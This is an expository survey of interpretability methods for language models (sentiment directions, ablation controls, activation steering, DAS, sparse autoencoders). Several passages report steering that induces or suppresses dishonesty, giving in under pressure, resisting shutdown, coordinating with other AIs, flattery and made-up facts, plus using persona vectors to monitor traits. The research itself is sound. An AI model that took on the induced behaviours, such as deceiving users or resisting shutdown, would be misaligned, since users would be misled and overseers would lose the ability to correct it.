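Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates praise from criticism. They wrote artificial film reviews with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods to find a direction:

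- Difference in means subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels and takes the line between their centres.
- A linear probe supplies the weights it uses to tell positive from negative.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels.
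- DAS learns the direction whose swap has the desired effect on the model's output.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret them as noisy estimates of a single direction. That is plausible in 768 dimensions, but a similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. The methods also didn't perform equally well in the next test.

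They swapped projections between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped. The real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. These are the results for each method's best layer:

| Method | Flipped, artificial reviews | Flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
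| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage because it trains directly on the effect, but it flipped more than half of the real reviews after training only on artificial ones. It flipped 49.0% of the real reviews when allowed two dimensions instead of one, and 39.4% when allowed three, probably because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the artificial reviews. The directions generalised best to real text near the middle of the network.

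The projection also changes with context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" has a negative projection in the first layers of GPT-2 small and a positive one later. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign flipped by layer 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. When they ablated the DAS directions at every layer and token, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would get 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

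Removing the direction only at commas reduced performance by 18 points, nearly half of the total effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation reduced it by 19 points. This suggests that most of the information the model used from the commas for this task lay along the sentiment direction.

The researchers first noticed this storage at commas in short stories where one character loves parties and another hates them. Pythia-2.8B had to predict whether one of the characters would feel excited or nervous about a gala. The researchers patched in activations for the opposite attitude and held the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't attend to other words instead. Patching the words before the comma lowered the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas lowered it by 37%, and patching both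 lowered it by 75%.

In a version with full stops, when the stories continued immediately, intervening on the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of intervening on the phrases before them. After 22 tokens of irrelevant text, it had 1.15 times the effect. The model apparently collects sentiment at punctuation and uses it later, so intervening only on emotional words would miss much of it.

One direction doesn't account for everything the model does with sentiment. In GPT-2 small, swapping the sentiment direction in the relevant attention heads at the adjective and verb flipped 58% of predictions on the artificial reviews, while swapping those heads' whole outputs flipped 97%. Tigges and colleagues also ask whether they found one general sentiment direction or only the main component of several related ones. Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason it couldn't separate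 the two inputs in the two-neuron network.

### Random and rejected directions as controls

Ablating a direction requires random controls, just as ablating attention heads does. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared removing a concept's direction with removing each of ten random directions, for 472 combinations of concept and model. In every case, removing the concept's direction caused the larger reduction in the separation between activations with and without the concept. The test did not measure the models' behaviour.

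A random direction is also a weak control. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, it accounts on average for 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. A stronger control is a direction that was proposed for the concept but failed validation, because researchers fitted it to similar data in the same way.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) uses such a direction to study models that abandon a correct answer under pressure. Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight models trivia questions and objected to their answers, for example with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Within each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it switched to a wrong one.

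To validate a direction, they scored it on questions left out of the fit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in has a higher projection than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 means no information. They had set a minimum of 0.70 in advance. No model below 7 billion parameters reached it. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

| Model | Validation score | Switched to a wrong answer, before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
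|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the direction with the highest score prevented about a quarter of the switches, and no other removal had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the threshold predicts whether removing it has an effect. The rejected direction had done better than shuffled labels, so a researcher who tested only for statistical significance would have accepted it.

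Three models are not much evidence for such a rule, and the rejected direction is a weaker control than it seems. The interval for its effect extends to −5.9, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B remains possible. The direction also comes from a different model, which might respond differently to any ablation. Llama's interval, however, excludes a reduction of 4.8 points. Qwen2.5 14B passed with 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but the researchers reached their spending limit before running the ablation.

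Aamir and Bin Adil's contrast set has the same kind of confound as the two-neuron example. Each model saw each question four times, each time with a different type of objection, such as an appeal to experts or an expression of disappointment. So when a model gave in to one objection and held firm against another on the same question, the two objections were of different types, and the direction may partly encode the type. To check this, they fitted a separate direction within each type, which keeps the type fixed but lets the questions vary. These directions had cosine similarities of between 0.28 and 0.81 with the original one. The original direction therefore doesn't seem to encode only the objection type, though the type may still contribute to it.

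Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, obtained a larger effect with a random control in the same model. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It asked a clarifying question instead of answering 42 of them. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means at layer 40, just before the model began its reply, and removed it at all 80 layers. Half of the requests served to find the direction and the other half to test it, and then the halves changed places:

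| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular sample of requests. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, which means that it did affect the computation but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification. (Adding the fitted direction had the opposite effect to removing it.)

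The ablated direction might represent the decision to ask a clarifying question, the ambiguity of the request, or a mixture of the two. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not written any of the replies. The probe used only the requests and predicted with 72% accuracy which ones the 70B model would ask about, compared with 87% for a probe on the 70B model itself (50% is chance). Requests that lead to clarifying questions tend to be more ambiguous, and both models can represent that ambiguity. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need ambiguous requests that the 70B model answers directly and clear ones that it asks about.

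## Adding a direction to change behaviour

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add a multiple of it to the activations, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to an activation, where v is the direction, or steering vector, and α is the strength. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Steering changes every activation's projection onto the direction by the same amount, whereas directional ablation sets every projection to the same value. Anyone who steers a model therefore assumes that the concept lies along one direction and that the same shift suits every input.

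### Steering the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, an activation's projection on the direction (0.940, 0.342) equals the first input, 0 or 1. Adding α times this direction raises O by 1.28α:

| Input | O at α = 0 | O at α = 1 | O at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1.80, False | −0.52, False | 0.12, True |
| 10 | −0.52, False | 0.76, True | 1.40, True |
| 01 | −1.20, False | 0.08, True | 0.72, True |
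| 11 | 0.08, True | 1.36, True | 2.00, True |

On input 01, the answer changes to True once α exceeds 0.94. At α = 1, the activation is identical to the one input 11 produces, and the algorithm also answers True when we set its first variable to true. On input 00, α = 1 produces the activation for input 10, and the answer correctly stays False.

At α = 1.5, input 00 gives True. Changing the first input alone could not produce this output, because the second input is still false. The added vector is long enough to push the sum past the threshold by itself.

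Even with α = 1, steering gives the wrong answer on input 10, where the first input is already true. It raises the projection to 2, a value that never occurs naturally, and the network answers True instead of False. An interchange intervention would set the projection to 1 and leave the answer unchanged. Steering therefore shows what an imposed value can cause, but the result is evidence about what the network normally computes only if that value occurs naturally.

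### Reading honesty and controlling it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combine two steps, which they call reading and control. To read a concept, they give the model pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. Principal component analysis of these differences gives a "reading vector", and an activation's projection on it serves as a score for the concept.

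To control the concept, the researchers add the vector, subtract it or project it out. They can also push each activation further towards whichever side it is already on. Subtracting the honesty vector changed a model's output from correctly naming Mount Everest as the highest mountain to stating that the highest mountain is in the United States.

They measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions for which the model gives the true answer the highest probability. For their contrasting prompts they used "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and they computed the reading vector from general instructions unrelated to the test:

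| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The contrast vector method runs each test question with both prompts and adds the difference for that question, which takes more than three times the computing. The adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to imitate these differences. The contrast vector gained 16.9 and 18.1 percentage points, while the fixed reading vector gained only 3.1 and 6.5, so most of the improvement didn't come from a single honesty direction that works for every question.

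Zou and colleagues also picked out the true answers from the smaller model's activations, with 55% to 59% accuracy. They interpret the gap between this and the 31% as dishonesty, since the model seems to contain the right answer but favours another. That interpretation assumes the model uses the information as some kind of belief, which reading the activations can't establish on its own.

Zou and colleagues found that the direction that best detects a concept may have little effect on a model's behaviour. They looked for a direction that distinguishes pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones. A probe trained by logistic regression classified the scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction barely changed the model's text. A direction built from the difference between prompts steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference in means did best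 overall across the three tests of classifying scenarios, adding the direction and removing it.

### Building a steering vector

Researchers developed several other steering methods in 2023, which differ in how they find the vector and where they add it:

| Method | How researchers find the vector | Where they add it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Difference between activations on one pair of prompts | Residual stream before one layer, usually at the start of the prompt |
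| Inference-time intervention | Difference in means between true and false answers, separately for each chosen attention head | Outputs of the chosen heads, for each new token |
| Contrastive activation addition | Average difference over many pairs of answers to the same question | Residual stream at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt |

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". To make GPT-2 XL talk about weddings, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the difference to the model's activations. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, up from about 2%. The effect was smaller in a test on a range of topics, where relevance to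 the chosen topic rose by 5% to 20%, except for art, where the gain was below 5%.

A single pair of prompts may differ in more than the intended concept, and the vector includes all the differences. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*) uses multiple-choice questions, ending each one once with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the other letter. It then averages the differences between the activations at the two letters. Everything before the letter is the same in both prompts, so it cancels out. The effect of the letter itself cancels only if the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

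They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The figures below are the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour. "Prompt" means a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asks for the behaviour:

| Behaviour | α = −1 | No steering | α = +1 | Prompt only | Prompt and α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
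| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Resisting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering had more effect than the prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two had the most effect on five. Flattery is an exception, because it became less likely whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. If the vector represented flattery in this model, adding it and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

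Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, chose their sites more selectively. They trained a truthfulness probe on every attention head in LLaMA-7B, the best of which reached 83.3% accuracy, and steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. Steering every head produced less than half the gain. They also compared directions using TruthfulQA's combined score for written answers. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment. Here too, the directions the probes used to classify were poor ones to steer with, raising the score from 30.5% to 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for a random direction and 42.3% for the difference in means.

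Alpaca improved the most, with its combined score rising from 32.5% to 65.1%. On the multiple-choice version, its accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The intervention evidently changed what Alpaca wrote much more than how it ranked the answers it was given.

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) automate the choice of examples. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a personality trait and computes the difference between mean activations with and without the trait. Developers can subtract this vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) has introduced by accident. They can also monitor the trait by projecting activations onto the vector, without changing them. Later work built ten such vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and found that adding them gives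 control over several traits at once.

### How far steering leaves the normal range

Li and colleagues measured the intervention's strength in standard deviations of the activations along each head's direction, and their preferred setting was 15. Even in the best head, a probe distinguished true answers from false ones only 83.3% of the time. If both groups follow bell curves, their averages are less than two standard deviations apart, so the intervention moved each head's output many times further than that gap.

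In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether such large shifts recreate a state that the model normally uses. They gave a Llama model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt with a "function vector", made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with correct examples. They repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with present-tense and past-tense verbs.

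Copying the activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones, and steering with a vector of natural size was similarly weak. Both should have worked if the steering vector recreates the model's normal state. The vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they produced 54% and 82% of the full effect, respectively. Qwen also responded to several other directions of the same length, so the success of its vector is little evidence that its particular direction matters.

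These are only two cases, chosen by the researchers because steering worked well in them. But natural-sized steering can work when a direction does carry a variable. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to write down a running state after each move in a sequence. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They added the average difference between the bit's two values, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is equivalent to α = 1 on input 01, although the researchers had trained the model to track the state this way.

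On the first version of this task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that carries the bit. It mostly acted through directions outside that subspace, which the answers alone would not show. Later layers may still have converted it into the same representation of the bit.

Large shifts also damage the text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the combined score rose with α and then fell. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the writing worse. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it moves from its usual region.

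The usual region may also be curved, and a straight shift then leaves it even at moderate strength. If the months lie on a circle, the straight line from March to September passes through the centre, which corresponds to no month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along straight paths with steering along the curve. Following the curve gave outputs much closer to those of the unmodified model.

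### Concepts with several carriers

Steering can show that a part influences the output even when removing that part has no effect. In the version of the two-neuron network where either neuron is enough to produce True, removing H1 on input 11 leaves the answer True. But raising H1 on input 00 to the value it has on input 11 changes the answer from False to True.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Many Are My Names*, which studies how Gemma-3-4B represents its speaker. Using directions from a sparse autoencoder, they compared the default assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. They argue that ablation would miss a direction's role because the autoencoder may split one concept across several directions and the model can recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary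 check, ablating one direction rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

Adding some of the directions made the model stop playing its role and comment, as an assistant, on how it would play it. Subtracting certain other directions, which normally make the writing more vivid, also made the model go back to responding as an assistant.

The researchers steered at twice each direction's highest recorded activation, which they acknowledge takes the model outside its normal range. For comparison, they steered with 150 random directions of similar size. Of these, 86 also had an effect consistent enough to pass the study's test, but the effects were mostly incoherent and none brought out the assistant. At the rate found among the selected directions, three or four of the 86 would be expected to bring it out. That none did is some evidence, though not overwhelming, that the effect is specific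 to the selected directions.

Steering along a direction can have a clear effect even when ablating it has none, but this doesn't prove that a concept has several carriers. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, the second unit is always 0, so removing it changes nothing, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2. A backup carrier would give the same two results, but recording values on ordinary inputs would distinguish it from this unit, whose value never changes. That check is not enough for every direction, because the diagonal in the same network varies with the input and also steers the output.

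### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, two existing ways to change a model's behaviour, on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

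They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score below is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains an edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
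| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best, and its lead was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one. The linear probe matched the difference in means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well, in line with Zou's and Li's results. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. So the simpler methods' low scores come partly from how researchers chose the direction, not only from using a single one.

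As the steering strength rose, the model followed instructions less well under every method. With steering in the earlier layers, the concept itself also eventually appeared less in the replies. The overall score measures usefulness as much as causal influence, because a vector that reliably brings up a concept scores zero if it also ruins the reply. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the direction doesn't carry the concept.

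Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the learned directions with supervision, steering came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, LoRA scored well below prompting.

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded, by contrast, that methods of this kind tend to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. AxBench's concepts are often about particular words or topics, which are easy to request in a prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered dispositions that chat training may have taught the model to suppress. Many of the surveyed comparisons also presumably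 come from researchers proposing a new steering method, who had more reason to tune that method than the prompt.

### Unreliable effects and side effects

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on a range of behaviours, using vectors built from several types of prompt. All of the vectors raised the average score, but they moved between 29% and 43% of individual samples the wrong way. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half of the samples moved the wrong way.

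The training examples can partly predict how reliably steering will work. If the differences between paired activations point in very different directions, their average may not represent any of the pairs well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering has larger effects, and moves fewer samples the wrong way, when the individual differences point in directions closer to their average. Variation in the length of the differences mattered much less. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steering works better when the activations with and without the concept are more clearly separated. Unreliable steering may be a sign that a concept doesn't lie along one direction, or that the examples express it inconsistently.

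Steering that works as intended usually changes other behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They found vectors that reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 or 52 of the 67, depending on the model. They steered each of these behaviours at five strengths, stopping before the text broke down, and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours. On average, steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 of the other 66. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. By contrast, many random directions had visible effects in Danilov's study, probably because the strengths there were much higher.

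A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made the replies either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, whatever the researchers had meant them to do. A vector for initiative, for example, may therefore seem to work partly because it makes the model write more.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation, and a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction could still change how often a model refuses. Ong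 and colleagues predicted side effects better by using only runs without steering to estimate how a shift would spread through the later layers. For the larger side effects, this method correctly predicted whether the other behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

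## What each method assumes about where a concept is located

Like steering, the other methods require the researcher to first choose which unit to change, and their results apply only to that unit. Patching a whole attention head doesn't show which direction in its output matters, and patching a single neuron can't rule out that the concept is represented by a direction combining that neuron with others.

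| Method | Unit assumed to carry the concept | Change made | What a positive result establishes | What a null result leaves open | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation of neurons and heads | One neuron, or one head's attention weights | Give the unit its value from a run on another input | Part of the input's effect passes through the unit | Many units may share the effect, or a head may pass it on by what it copies | Effects measured one unit at a time describe how the units work together |
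| Patching of sites | A component's whole output, or the residual stream, at one layer and position | Copy the activation from another run | The site holds a difference between the two inputs that can change the answer | Another site may hold the same information | The two inputs differ only in the concept |
| Interchange with neuron-aligned variables | A separate group of neurons for each variable of an algorithm | Swap the group in the network and the variable in the algorithm | The network responds to these swaps as the algorithm predicts | The algorithm may be right and the map wrong | Each variable has its own neurons |
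| DAS | A linear subspace at one site | Swap the projections on learned directions | Some subspace has the predicted effect | The variable may be at another site or in a non-linear form | The unmodified network uses the subspace in the same way |
| Directional ablation | One direction, or a few | Remove the projection, at one site or everywhere | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | Other directions or backup components may carry the concept | The direction contains the concept and little else |
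| Steering | One direction | Add the same vector to every activation | A push along the direction can cause the behaviour | The strength, the site or the direction may be wrong | One shift suits every input and keeps activations near their normal range |

### Choosing a unit or searching for one

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues distinguish units that are already part of the network, such as neurons and heads, from directions that mix neurons, which researchers can find only with an extra tool such as a classifier or an autoencoder. A researcher can test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one. Testing every group of neurons is harder, since even 50 neurons form more than a quadrillion groups, and testing every direction is impossible because there are infinitely many. DAS, directional ablation and steering therefore rely on a search, and the result depends on the search's objective.

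The difference in means uses only the activations to find a direction, whereas DAS uses the effect on the output. This helps explain why DAS flipped the most film reviews in the sentiment experiments. Swapping the DAS direction can change the output more than copying the whole activation does, although the direction is only part of that activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traces most of this excess to how researchers train DAS.

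The same thing can happen in the two-neuron network. Changing the input from 10 to 11 switches on x2 and raises O by 0.60. Suppose we copy only the projection on a direction d of unit length from the run on 11 into the run on 10. O then rises by

(w · d)(Δ · d)

where Δ = (−0.34, 0.94) is the change in the two neurons and w = (1, 1) is how much O rises with each of them.

| What we copy | Direction | Rise in O |
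|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | (none) | 0.60 |
| The direction that carries x2 | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 |
| H2 alone | (0, 1) | 0.94 |
| The direction with the largest effect | (0.22, 0.98) | 1.01 |

Copying H2 alone has more effect than copying both neurons, because H1 would have pulled O back down by 0.34. A search for the largest effect would choose the last direction, which isn't the one that carries x2. If we copy the projection onto that direction from a run on 11 into a run on 01, O rises by 0.64, although it shouldn't change because x2 is true in both runs.

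Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. The sum is exact if the output responds linearly and approximate otherwise. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite direction. They tested this in 14 models by training DAS on the last activation before the output. When trained with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, DAS had a far larger effect than changing the whole input (three times as large for film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B). Its effect stayed close to that of changing the input when they used squared error to train it to match that effect.

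Training with cross-entropy also gave DAS a larger effect than the whole-activation patch at most sites inside the network, including some where that patch had no significant effect. The directions in the dispute over the subspace illusion are similar. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept, and researchers who report a DAS result should also report the whole-activation patch. The difference often doesn't show up in IIA, because a larger effect can't raise the count of target answers where the whole-activation patch already produces them.

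### One site or every layer

Researchers usually patch, interchange or steer at one site. Copying every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as changing the input, because everything later is computed from that layer, but copying a single position may have a different effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying the activation at only one of these words in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. A moderate effect at one position may therefore mean that a second position holds the same information. Effects measured at separate sites also may not add up, because components interact.

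Ablating a direction at every layer and position stops later layers from restoring it, but a positive result then no longer shows where the network uses the direction.

### Pairs, labels and algorithms

Mediation and patching require only pairs of inputs and a score. The difference in means also requires a label for each input, or prompts written to contrast with each other. Interchange interventions and DAS require an algorithm, which the researcher must write before knowing how the network works.

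Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the answer the algorithm gives after a swap. They replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing among them. One of their questions asks what color coconuts are and offers four colors labelled X, C, P and A. The list is those four labels, and the rule is to choose the label in the position the model prefers on the source question. If the model chooses the second option for coconuts and the fourth on the source question, the swap should change its answer from C to A.

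Researchers then train a subspace in much the same way as DAS. They don't need to supply correct answers, because the model's own probabilities determine which position it prefers. With equal data and training, the method performs about as well as DAS on the benchmark described below. On science questions, its subspace predicted the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. Researchers can also use the list to request an answer without a source input. After training for both purposes, this worked in 94.8% of new cases.

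For some tasks, researchers still have to solve the problem to write the list. To study carrying in addition, for example, they have to list the sums with and without the carried one. The result also supports a weaker claim than a match with an algorithm would, because a list of answers doesn't describe the steps that lead to them. The method still assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace at the chosen site.

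### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers another kind of unit, which researchers obtain without labels or an algorithm. It approximates an activation h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from the autoencoder's dictionary, and each f is a number that measures how active the corresponding feature is. An encoder computes the f values from h, so a feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping most f values at zero, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the k largest. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them. To intervene, they set one f to zero or to another value.

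*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) builds circuits from features instead of heads or neurons and edits models through those features, which is important evidence that features can serve as causal units. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) cites it as one case where interpretability gave finer control over a model than standard training or prompting. Compact circuits may not require features, though, since Arora and colleagues found an equally compact circuit of MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement.

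The evidence against features concerns what we can conclude from their directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represents 22 of them well and drops the other 10. Bal trained two autoencoders on its activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and applied a common kind of test, which counted a known feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature on its own 500 times to check whether the matching autoencoder feature became active, and measured the effect of removing it.

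The good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matches never became active. The poor one recovered 18, of which 3 never became active. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so these matches fail the ablation test even though their directions are almost perfect. The two in the good autoencoder had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

A network sometimes stores two features on one line, in opposite directions. Suppose feature A moves an activation to +1 and feature B moves it to −1. The autoencoder learns one direction for the line, pointing towards A, and its encoder sets negative values to zero. When B is present, the learned feature's activation f is therefore zero, even though B's direction matches the learned one exactly if we ignore the sign.

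Bal could still steer B through the same direction by giving f a negative value, which the encoder never produces. In five such pairs, removal had no effect, but steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. A researcher would therefore conclude that the feature plays no role if they only removed it, but that it works well if they only steered with it.

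Most of this evidence comes from a toy network, where 20 of the good autoencoder's 22 matches became active. When Bal tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only 7 had a close enough match, and 1 of those was inert. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often matches are inert. Bal also found that a few dictionary directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is a reason to distrust a nearest match even when it is active.

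It is also unclear whether an autoencoder finds the network's own units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Features of the larger autoencoder could also be broken down into combinations of other features.

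### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these units on the same tasks: the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's color, school science questions, and RAVEL, a dataset of questions about a city's country, continent or language. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small, and a network trained to contain a known circuit. Not every model can do every task.

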